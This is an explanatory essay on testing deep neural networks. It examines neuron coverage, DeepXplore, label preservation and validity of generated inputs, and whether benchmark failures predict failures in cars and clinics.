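# Why failures found by testing deep networks on benchmarks may not predict failures in cars and clinics

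## What it means to test a deep network

A deep network is a computer model with many layers of simple computing units, called neurons, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks classify photographs, steer experimental cars and flag signs of disease in medical images. Testing a network means running it on inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers, in the hope of finding mistakes before users do.

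Software engineers have built many tools that search for these mistakes automatically, and they often cite accidents to justify them. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025), for example, opens with a fatal crash of a car on autopilot, then evaluates four tools on three publicly available image classifiers, the simplest of which reads handwritten digits. It is unclear whether the failures a tool finds in a digit reader predict how a car or a diagnostic system will fail.

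### Learning from labelled examples

A network that reads handwritten digits is the easiest example to follow. Its dataset, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9, the correct answer. The network receives the image as 784 numbers, one per pixel. It multiplies and adds them, layer after layer, using adjustable values called weights, and produces ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

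Before training, a deep network's answers are worthless. In the usual training procedure, described by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), practitioners show the network a few examples, compute its outputs and errors, and move each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. They repeat this over many small batches until the average error stops falling. Nobody writes down what a 7 is, and if the training images contain no sevens with a bar through the stem, the procedure does not add any.

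A network might also do well on its training images by memorising them, so practitioners keep some labelled images out of training and measure accuracy on those. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the measure as

$$\gamma_{test} = \frac{1}{|D_{test}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{test}} I[f(x)=y]$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $y$ is the label, and $I$ equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. It is simply the share of correct answers on the test set $D_{test}$. What a user wants to know is the same average over every image the network could meet, in true proportion, and nobody has that collection. The test-set figure approximates it if the test set is large and comes from the same population. In practice the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, which is a weaker guarantee.

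Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, and it puts all models on one scale. It has become the field's standard for judging its own work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, but also notes that there are many reasons why results do not carry over well to the real world.

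Researchers compare test methods on benchmark models, which are publicly available networks trained on standard datasets. Mzoughi and colleagues used a typical set: LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST; VGG16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes; and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### An input that nobody has labelled

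A network may correctly label an image of a 7 from the MNIST test set, but label it 1 after a tester fades part of the top bar. A test input generator is a program that produces many such inputs, usually by altering existing ones, to find the network's errors.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, sort test generators by what they alter. Some change an image's pixels directly. Others use a second network that has learned to produce images of digits from a short list of numbers; the generator changes a number in the list to turn an image of a 7 into a different image of a 7. A third group redraws the 7 as a set of curves, moves their control points, and turns the curves back into pixels. Many generators also try to raise neuron coverage, the share of the tested network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold.

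A failure is an output or behaviour that is wrong for the task, such as a 1 returned for a 7. If a tester fades a picture of a 7 and the network returns a 1, that is a failure only if the faded picture is still a 7, and no label exists for it. Testers of ordinary software call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A perfect oracle would always give the right answer, but nobody has one outside trivial cases. The last resort is a person who looks at each output, but a generator can produce far more pictures of 7s than anyone will look at.

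Testers usually avoid labeling new images by altering labeled ones slightly and reusing their labels. This assumes label preservation, meaning that the altered image still deserves the original's label. The method is an instance of metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces to 1998. The tester states a relation once (a slightly faded digit keeps its label), alters a source image to get a follow-up image, runs the network on both, and reports a failure if the relation does not hold. The same relation can be used to check millions of images without new labels.

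Borrowing the original image's label saves work, but the label may not fit the altered image. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. Suppose the tester fades the bar of a 7 so far that any person would call the result a 1. The borrowed label is still 7, so the oracle rejects the correct answer, 1, and accepts the wrong answer, 7. This one bad label makes the oracle both incomplete and unsound. The tool reports a false failure if the network returns 1 and misses a real one if it returns 7.

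A deep network accepts any input of the right dimensions, as Riccio and Tonella point out, whereas a conventional square-root function can check its input and reject a negative number. An animal classifier given a picture of a car returns an animal, and the digit reader returns a digit for a photograph of a shoe shrunk to 28 by 28 grey pixels. The network's output scores are not a reliable way to detect such inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that no person could recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautions against reading the output probability as confidence.

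### Attack and ordinary variation

Someone who wants a machine to misread a 7 as a 1 can search for the exact pixels that cause the error. Bad light, a dry pen or a dirty lens can also cause errors, but nobody selects them for that purpose. Byun and colleagues complain that much of the testing literature doesn't distinguish these situations, and they separate three properties.

Adversarial robustness concerns the attacker. A network has it around an image $x$ if no change of size $\delta$ or less alters the answer:

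$$\forall x' : \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \delta \implies f(x) = f(x')$$

A single counterexample refutes a claim of adversarial robustness, however improbable it would be in ordinary use. Corruption robustness is the network's average performance under disturbances such as sensor noise or a change in brightness, each weighted by how often it occurs. Generalisation is broader and means answering correctly on any unseen data from the population the network is meant to serve, disturbed or not. Byun and colleagues liken testing for adversarial robustness to penetration testing, in which a hired expert tries to break into a system, and testing for generalisation to ordinary functional testing. They considered it unknown whether success in adversarial robustness goes with success in generalisation.

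Some generators are better suited to simulating attacks. Riccio and Tonella judge that tools which alter raw pixels mostly imitate malicious changes, since the corruptions they produce are unlikely to arise in the field unless the camera malfunctions. These tools also stay close to the images they start from, so a tool that can change a handwritten 7 only imperceptibly will never produce a 7 in someone else's handwriting. That may not matter much for security work, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how a digit reader will cope with next month's letters.

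### From a misread 7 to harm

Suppose the digit reader is part of a machine that sorts letters by postcode, and a generator has found the faded 7. Several things must be true before we can infer anything from that finding about misdelivered letters.

A reported failure is real only if the input is valid and its expected label is right. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain. The faded 7 may have become a smudge with no correct label, which makes the "failure" an artefact of the tool. It may also have become a good 1, which is a valid input with the wrong expected label, so checking validity alone would not catch the problem. An input can also be valid without being realistic, such as an obvious 7 in a strange striped texture unlike anyone's handwriting.

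A second difficulty is that many failures can share one underlying cause, called a fault. Byun and colleagues locate faults in the training data, the model's definition or the software that trains it. If the training images include too few sevens with a short top bar, a test generator can make a thousand such sevens and report a thousand failures, all caused by that one gap. *CAFD* (2026) therefore calls it highly misleading to compare testing methods by the number of failures they find.

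Faults are hard to count because researchers do not agree on what a fault is. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a definition that requires a human mistake in development or training. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) instead defines a "fault type" by the true label and the wrong answer, so every 7 taken for a 1 belongs to the same type, and a digit reader can have at most 90 types (ten true labels times nine wrong answers). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups failing images by their features and counts the groups, but acknowledges that this only approximates the number of faults. A faded 7 and a 7 with a bar through the stem, both read as 1, would count as one fault by label and perhaps two by grouping. Because no network is fully accurate, a misclassification does not by itself imply a bug, as *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization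 in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes.

Whether a network's mistake does any damage also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the network in a mail sorter misreads a digit in a postcode as a 1. If the sorter compares the postcode with the name of the town and sends mismatches to a clerk, the letter still arrives. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes an error, which is a wrong state inside a system, from a failure of the service the system delivers. Many errors never become failures, so what counts as a failure of the network can be only an error in the sorter.

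Engineers therefore test at two levels. Model-level testing, also called offline testing, examines the network alone, on single fixed inputs; *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares it to the unit testing of ordinary software. System-level testing, or online testing, examines the network inside the system it controls, where each output affects the next input. The difference is small for a letter sorter, because its reading of one envelope doesn't affect the next, but large for a car. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle. A slightly wrong angle moves the car, which changes the next image and so the next angle. Small errors can add up, or later outputs can correct them. An offline test measures the error in the predicted angle for each image, while an online test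 can check outcomes people care about, such as whether the car left the road. Online testing is also slower, more expensive and, on a real road, dangerous, so most of it takes place in simulators.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the corresponding physical one. The faded 7, for example, exists only as an array of numbers. If someone prints it on an envelope and photographs it, the ink, lens, lighting and angle all change the pixels, and the pattern that made the network answer 1 may be lost. For a car, the result also depends on the tyres, the brakes and the delay between camera and steering wheel.

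How often would anybody write such a 7? The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and write the probability of a misclassification in use as

$$\lambda = \sum_{i} Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network errs there. With invented numbers and just two kinds of 7: let the network err on one plain 7 in a thousand and on half of all crossed ones. Where 2 per cent of sevens have the cross, it misreads about 1.1 per cent of them. Where half do, it misreads about 25 per cent. The network is the same in both places, and a generator would find the same failures in it.

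Test sets rarely reflect the profile, since developers tend to collect training data with similar numbers of each class so that the network performs acceptably on all of them. The profile can also change after deployment, as the same group notes in a companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as a new mix of familiar sevens or sevens of a kind that the training images never included. An attacker invalidates the calculation by choosing the inputs, which can make a rare input as common as the attacker likes. Zhao and colleagues leave attackers out of their method partly for that reason.

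The analysis so far starts with a failure that a tool has found and considers whether it matters. Another approach is to start with how the network is used and identify failures that the tests could never have represented. A generator that makes small changes to an MNIST 7 will only produce single digits in a small grey frame, however long it searches. It cannot produce two digits that touch, an envelope that went through the machine upside down, or a postcode format introduced after the designers had finished. With the new postcode format, the network might meet its specification exactly. Avižienis and colleagues still count that as a failure if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

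## DeepXplore and the measure called neuron coverage

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, gives programmers a rough guide to whether they have tested ordinary software enough. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a counterpart for deep networks, called neuron coverage, and introduced a tool that raises it while searching for errors. A small research field followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and traced the earliest to 2017.

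Pei and colleagues open their paper with two accidents, a Google car that hit a bus and a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a trailer, and assert that neither company had such a case in its test set. They tested fifteen networks, some published by other researchers and some they trained themselves on public data. They did not test either company's system.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

DeepXplore finds errors without labels by running several networks trained for the same task on the same input. If two digit readers return 7 and a third returns 1, at least one of them is wrong, even though nobody has labeled the picture. Software engineers call this differential testing and have long used it on compilers and PDF viewers.

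The tool starts from a seed, an existing picture that all the networks put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random, picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far, and changes the picture so as to increase

$$obj(x) = \Big(\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\Big) + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the idle neuron. The part in large brackets grows when network $j$ gives the original class a lower probability and the other networks' probabilities stay the same. The last term grows as the idle neuron's output rises. The tester sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to balance these aims. As an invented example, let $\lambda_1 = 1$ and suppose three digit-reading networks give a seed picture probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 of being a 7. If the tool has picked the third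 as network $j$, the bracket equals 0.93. If the tool then finds a version of the picture with probabilities 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, the bracket rises to 1.35, and the third network has probably changed its answer.

The tool finds such a version by computing a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves the whole image a small step in the direction of the gradient, computes a new gradient, and repeats until network $j$ disagrees with the rest. DeepXplore uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the image instead of the weights.

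An unrestricted search could change the pixels in ways that no camera would produce, so Pei and colleagues added constraints. The tool imitates a change of light by brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount, and the average of the gradient determines which. It imitates something in front of the lens by altering only the pixels inside one small rectangle, which it may place anywhere, and dirt on the lens by darkening several tiny patches. In Android apps, it may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, but may not delete any, so that the app still works.

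Pei and colleagues gave the tool 2,000 seeds for each network. For the three kinds of image they allowed only the change of light.

| Data | Networks | Disagreements found per network | Neuron coverage of ten ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 827 to 1,968 | 25.7 to 33.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 0.3 to 1.5% |
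| Udacity driving video | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720 to 1,930 | 2.5 to 3.9% |
| PDF files | three malware detectors | 789 to 1,253 | 17.3 to 19.8% |
| Android apps | three malware detectors | 2,000 each | 10 to 28.6% |

In total, the tool found 24,470 disagreements from 30,000 starting points, taking about a second for each on average. These counts are a poor measure of the networks' quality. The tool found 1,073 disagreements for LeNet-1 and 1,968 for LeNet-4, although the two differ in accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The three Android detectors all reached the maximum of 2,000, although their accuracy ranges from 92.7 to 98.6 per cent. When a search succeeds from almost any starting point, the count depends mostly on how long the search runs.

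A disagreement is also weaker evidence than a wrong label. It does not show which network is wrong, and in steering there may be no error at all, since two slightly different angles can both keep a car in its lane. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered that unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their own three networks for reading digits learned from the same 60,000 images, so they have the same gaps and may well agree on a wrong answer. This matters for cars and clinics, where people would most like to know about situations for which nobody collected data.

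One example in DeepXplore pairs a frame of driving video with a slightly darker copy. The steering network outputs a left turn for the original and a right turn, towards a guard rail, for the copy. The paper describes this as a car crashing into the rail, although the network only output a number and no car moved.

### Neurons and lines of code

Write $out(n,x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$. For a set of tests $T$, a threshold $t$ and a network with the set of neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

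$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ out(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Pei and colleagues print "for all $x$" where their text requires "at least one $x$", evidently a slip. They illustrate neuron coverage with a toy network of eight neurons. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. If a second picture, of a face, activates four neurons, including two that the first picture did not, coverage rises to 7/8. Another picture of a red car that activates the same five neurons as the first does not increase coverage.

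The choice of threshold changes the score a good deal. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same outputs give a coverage of 0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.17 at a threshold of 0.75. No threshold is obviously right, whereas code coverage doesn't need one because a line of code has either run or not.

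Programmers measure code coverage because a line that no test has run could contain an undetected bug. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves for one particular input value, which random tests will almost never hit. They argue that a neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so a neuron that no test has activated is like a line of code that no test has run. They imagine a network with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. It might mistake a clown for a car, and ordinary testing would miss the error because few pictures contain a red nose.

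Neuron coverage would also miss the red-nosed clown. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and an ordinary red car activates the red one, so those two pictures cover both neurons without a clown. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a single picture with a vehicle and a stop sign covers the neurons for both. A tool that aims only to increase coverage then gains nothing by testing a stop sign alone. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ patterns of active and idle neurons, but neuron coverage counts at most $n$ neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that each neuron has its own feature, and reproduce a visualisation of neurons that respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars.

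To support neuron coverage as a measure, Pei and colleagues first showed that ten random inputs execute all of a network's code while covering at most a third of its neurons. This rules out code coverage as a useful measure, since the same few lines run for every image, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is any better at finding errors. They then compared pairs of MNIST images in LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average and two images of different digits about 46, so the pattern of activity does reflect what is in the picture.

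In their third experiment, Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 digits with the coverage term off and then with it on, making this comparison three times. Turning the term on raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. The average distance between a generated image and its seed rose each time, in one run from 195 to 253. They accept finding fewer disagreements because many failures can share one cause, and they take the greater distance as a sign of variety. But distance from the seed is an awkward measure of variety, because a heavily altered image scores well whether or not it resembles anything a camera would see.

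The networks labelled 100 of DeepXplore's images by majority vote. Adding these images to the training data raised the accuracy of three networks that read digits by 1 to 3 per cent more than adding 100 random or adversarial images did.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tests steering networks by altering frames of driving video with artificial rain and fog or with geometric changes such as rotation, using neuron coverage to guide the choice of alterations. It needs only one network, because its oracle is a metamorphic relation: a driver would steer much the same way in light rain, so the altered frame keeps the steering angle of the original. Almost any alteration moves the predicted angle a little, so the tester has to allow some tolerance, and the number of errors depends on that tolerance. In their own work on steering networks, Harel-Canada and colleagues sorted the angles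 into 25 intervals of two degrees each. Under such a rule, a shift of a tenth of a degree counts as an error if it crosses a boundary, while a shift of nearly two degrees may not count if it stays within one interval. *DeepTest* also works at the model level, on single frames.

### What happens when a tool pursues coverage

Tian and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that coverage goes together with finding defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by raising coverage on purpose. They took two standard attacks, algorithms that look for small pixel changes that make a network err, and gave them a further aim. For one of the attacks the problem becomes

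$$\min_{\delta}\ \alpha L(h(x+\delta),y) + \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda \sum_l div(out_l(x+\delta),U)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture $x$, the first term is small when the network $h$ gets the label $y$ wrong, and the second keeps the change small. The last term measures how far the activity of the neurons in each layer $l$ is from an even spread $U$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on idle neurons to become active.

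They built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for four networks that read digits, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks. For every suite they measured coverage at four thresholds and the share of images the network got wrong. They also scored how natural the photographs looked, using two automatic measures from research on image generation, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. This gave 64 correlations between coverage and each of the three properties: errors found, naturalness and evenness. For errors found, only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive and 33 were negative. For naturalness, 1 was strongly positive and 44 were negative, and for evenness, 3 were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

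Evenness is lost because some digits activate more neurons than others. An 8 activates the most and a 6 the fewest, so a tool can raise coverage by making every image look like an 8. In one trial, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit that the network read correctly and altered them to increase coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then read 45 per cent of the images as 8.

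They also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found much the same lack of correlation. Many of the driving scenes came out completely white but kept their original steering angles. DeepXplore's lighting constraint would allow this, since repeatedly adding the same amount to every pixel eventually turns an image white. Networks that disagree about a white image have not made a driving error. Someone would have to look at the images to find out how many of the original 24,470 disagreements were of this sort.

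The paper's tables do not fully support its summary, that higher coverage leads to fewer defects. Averaged over the networks, the correlations between coverage and errors lie between −0.38 and 0.10, and most are close to zero. For one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations are moderately positive. On one of the steering networks, the extra term lowered coverage on average at the two higher thresholds, so the driving experiment did not fully work as intended. Some of the drop in defects found also follows from the design, because an algorithm with a second goal usually does worse on its first. The attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of images with $\lambda$ at zero and on 35 per cent at its highest setting. The safer reading is that coverage has no dependable relation to errors found, and that pursuing it reduces how many are found. DeepXplore's coverage term likewise reduced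 the number of disagreements. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless, and they describe their result as a lack of correlation.

Yan and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network improves after retraining on tests that raise coverage. They used DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that alters images at random, and found that the retrained networks did not improve steadily as coverage rose. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with nine models and four datasets, one of which contained higher-resolution satellite images.

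They split the training images into parts, altered one part at a time, and kept the altered images that the network misclassified and that activated new neurons. They added these to the training data, retrained the network, and measured the result, mainly by how well it handled adversarial images. As in the first study, none of the measures of quality rose steadily with coverage. Yang and colleagues then made a comparison that isolates the effect of coverage fairly well, retraining some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that left it unchanged. Across eleven measures of quality, they found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A test of this kind could have missed a small benefit, but the result gives testers no good reason to discard misclassified images for adding no coverage.

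The replication also confirmed that plain attacks, which follow the gradient and ignore coverage, cause more misreadings than DeepHunter does. But the two kinds of tool seem to find different weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on images from the attacks, the networks still failed on DeepHunter's images, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the failures that the attacks had found. Yan and colleagues had attributed this difference to alterations such as rotation and blurring, which attacks of this type cannot make. But when Yang and colleagues removed those alterations from DeepHunter, retraining still did not fix the failures it found. These results are a reason to use more than one kind of tool, but they do not show that the coverage score makes DeepHunter useful.

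### Finer measures

Defenders of coverage can answer that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only its crudest form, in which a neuron is either on or off. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, had already proposed a set of finer measures. One of them records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

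$$KMNC = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S^n_m : \exists x \in T,\ out(n,x) \in S^n_m\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and that range is divided into five equal sections, tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five sections, for a score of 0.4. An output of 12 falls outside the range, and a separate measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts such cases above and below it. Other measures record which neurons are most active in each layer. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), an early review, describes the results as promising and boundary coverage as a fair approximation of a network's rare behaviour.

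Other proposals address the problem in the clown example. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCover, whose criteria follow how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, and DeepCT, which borrows from combinatorial testing, the practice of trying settings in combination. A measure that required nose and red together would at least show that no test had both. But the number of combinations becomes unmanageable long before a network reaches the size of ResNet50, which has 94,059 neurons, unless the tester settles for a small selection of them.

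Much of the early support for the finer measures shows only that images which cause errors also produce unusual activity. Ma and colleagues, for example, added adversarial images to a test set and saw most of the scores go up. A tester needs evidence that images which produce unusual activity tend to reveal errors worth knowing about, but a white rectangle may well push neurons outside their training range too. Yang and colleagues tracked several of the finer measures as they enlarged their training sets, and the quality of the networks did not follow those either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, which groups failing images by their features, also found coverage a poor guide to the number of groups.

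New tools nevertheless kept appearing. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter and a later tool, ADAPT, which both try to raise the finer measures. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) adds neuron path coverage to the list but states that high coverage cannot show that a testing approach is effective. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of testing assumes that greater coverage makes tests more likely to uncover errors, and they still listed the correlation between coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open challenges. They also described a more modest use, in which coverage helps a tester choose which images from a large unlabelled pile to pay someone to label. For this, coverage only has to beat random choice or another easy method of selection.

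### Full coverage with errors remaining

The figures in the original paper suggest that a test set can reach full neuron coverage and still leave many failures to find. Pei and colleagues tested three PDF malware detectors on an ordinary test set of 10,000 files, which they had not chosen with coverage in mind. The set reached 100 per cent neuron coverage, and the detectors were about 96 per cent accurate on it. For each detector, DeepXplore then used 2,000 of those files as seeds and found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements.

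Full coverage also takes few images and little time to reach. DeepXplore reached it for the driving networks in about 12 seconds, using tests made from 12 frames of video and leaving out some layers whose neurons were hard to activate. For the ImageNet networks it needed 35 photographs and less than a minute. Variations on 12 frames would not be an adequate test of a steering system, even with full coverage.

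A high score means that nearly every neuron the tester counted had an output above the chosen threshold on at least one test. A low score may be more useful in practice. If a large group of neurons stays below the threshold, the tester can look for pictures that activate them and may discover, for example, that the test set has no night scenes. But the score depends only on the network and the tests. It doesn't measure whether the pictures are valid, whether their labels are right or how often a car would meet such scenes, so two test suites with the same score can differ completely in what they reveal about driving.

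## Whether generated images are valid and keep their labels

Someone has to look at the images to find out how many of a tool's reported failures are real. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site to assess images for five test input generators and three datasets. For every image, a network had given an answer that differed from the seed's label. The assessors chose what each image showed, or marked it as showing nothing relevant. Riccio and Tonella used these answers to determine whether each image was valid and, if so, whether it still deserved the seed's label.

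### Three ways to alter a 5

DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. DLFuzz adds slight noise that makes an error more likely and raises neuron coverage. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to look for errors by one network instead of disagreements among several.

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network that produces images from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the vector. Feature Perturbations changes the output of the model's first layers, which control broad features of the image, and, unlike Sinvad, keeps the changed values within the range that occurred in training.

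DeepJanus represents the digit as curves and alters the curves to generate new images. This method requires a workable model of the object, and Riccio and Tonella found none for the photographs in ImageNet.

Each tool supplied 100 failures on MNIST and 100 on SVHN (small colour photographs of digits from house number plates), and every tool except DeepJanus also supplied 20 on ImageNet. All the digit seeds were 5s and all the ImageNet seeds were pizzas. Two people assessed each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of the remaining images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

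| Tool | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81, 92 | 77, 79 | 90, 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100, 99 | 96, 50 | 100, 95 |
| Sinvad | 100, 58 | 90, 9 | 60, 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99, 54 | 81, 46 | 100, 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100, 93 | 61, 9 | not run |

Validity was high nearly everywhere, but images kept their labels much less reliably. On house numbers, only 38 per cent of valid images kept their label, averaged over the five tools.

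Of every 100 failures Sinvad reported on house numbers, counting only those on which the assessors agreed, 90 were valid images, but only 9 per cent of those kept their label, so about 8 were real misclassifications. The other 82 or so valid images were recognisable house numbers with the wrong expected label. In one, a 5 had turned into what people read as a 1. Sinvad searches for an image that the network no longer classifies as a 5, and it can succeed either by causing a misclassification or by generating a different digit.

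Half of the valid images that DLFuzz generated from house numbers lost their label, which is harder to explain because slight noise should not turn a 5 into another digit. House number photographs are blurry and sometimes include part of the neighbouring digit, so the assessors may have misread some images that still showed the original digit. Asking people to label the unmodified seed images as well would show how much of the loss comes from the tools.

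With every tool, at least 83 per cent of the valid ImageNet images kept their label. Labels may be easier to keep here than on digits because a stroke or two can turn a 5 into a 6, while a pizza looks unlike most other things. But the samples were tiny. The assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images and found 6 of them valid, so its 83 per cent is five images out of six. The results may also not hold for classes other than the one digit and one food tested.

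### Automatic checks of validity

Human inspection is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, SelfOracle and DAIV, which both use a variational autoencoder. This consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images and keeps the distribution of latent vectors close to a standard normal. The autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding images like those in its training set and tends to do worse on others, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image.

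The validators differ in how they decide that an error is too large. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a type of skewed curve, to the errors $e$ on the training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms $\alpha$, and the threshold $\theta$ follows from

$$P(e > \theta) = \alpha$$

Riccio and Tonella set $\alpha$ to 0.0001, so SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. DAIV needs a second dataset of images outside the classifier's task, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates those images from ordinary ones.

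The validators agreed with people on 78 per cent of images on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. Their figures suggest a less favourable reading, because people judged most of the images valid. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people on 96 per cent of MNIST images, 81 per cent of house numbers and 87 per cent of ImageNet images. SelfOracle agreed with them on 83, 76 and 87 per cent respectively, and DAIV on 67, 70 and 87 per cent. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the six that people had rejected.

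Their errors on DeepXplore's digits were worse. People accepted 75 of these images and rejected 18, some of which were almost entirely white or black. SelfOracle accepted all 18 that people rejected, and rejected 60 of the 75 that people accepted. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a little grey in the background makes an image unusual for SelfOracle's autoencoder, even though a person barely notices it. SelfOracle also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read most of them.

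Neither validator checks labels. If a 5 turns into a clear 1, the autoencoder should rebuild it well, because the training set contains many 1s. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) brings people back into the validation process and compares validators on industrial images and a dataset derived from CIFAR-10. It claims to be the first such comparison on industrial data.

### How the ranking changes with the dataset

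Mzoughi and colleagues compared four tools without human assessors. Two were Sinvad and the coverage-guided DeepHunter. The third, DeepFault, looks for neurons associated with wrong answers and alters images to activate them. The fourth, AdvGAN, trains a network to produce misleading perturbations in a single step. For each dataset, the team used 1,000 images that the tested network had classified correctly.

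Their detection rate is the percentage of those images from which a tool made at least one misclassified version. They measured naturalness with LPIPS, which compares the features another network extracts from the original and altered images. A lower LPIPS means the two images are more alike. The table gives the detection rate first, then LPIPS.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
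| DeepHunter | 71.4%, 0.45 | 72.0%, 0.23 | 34.0%, 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| Sinvad | 89.0%, 0.29 | 52.3%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.94 |

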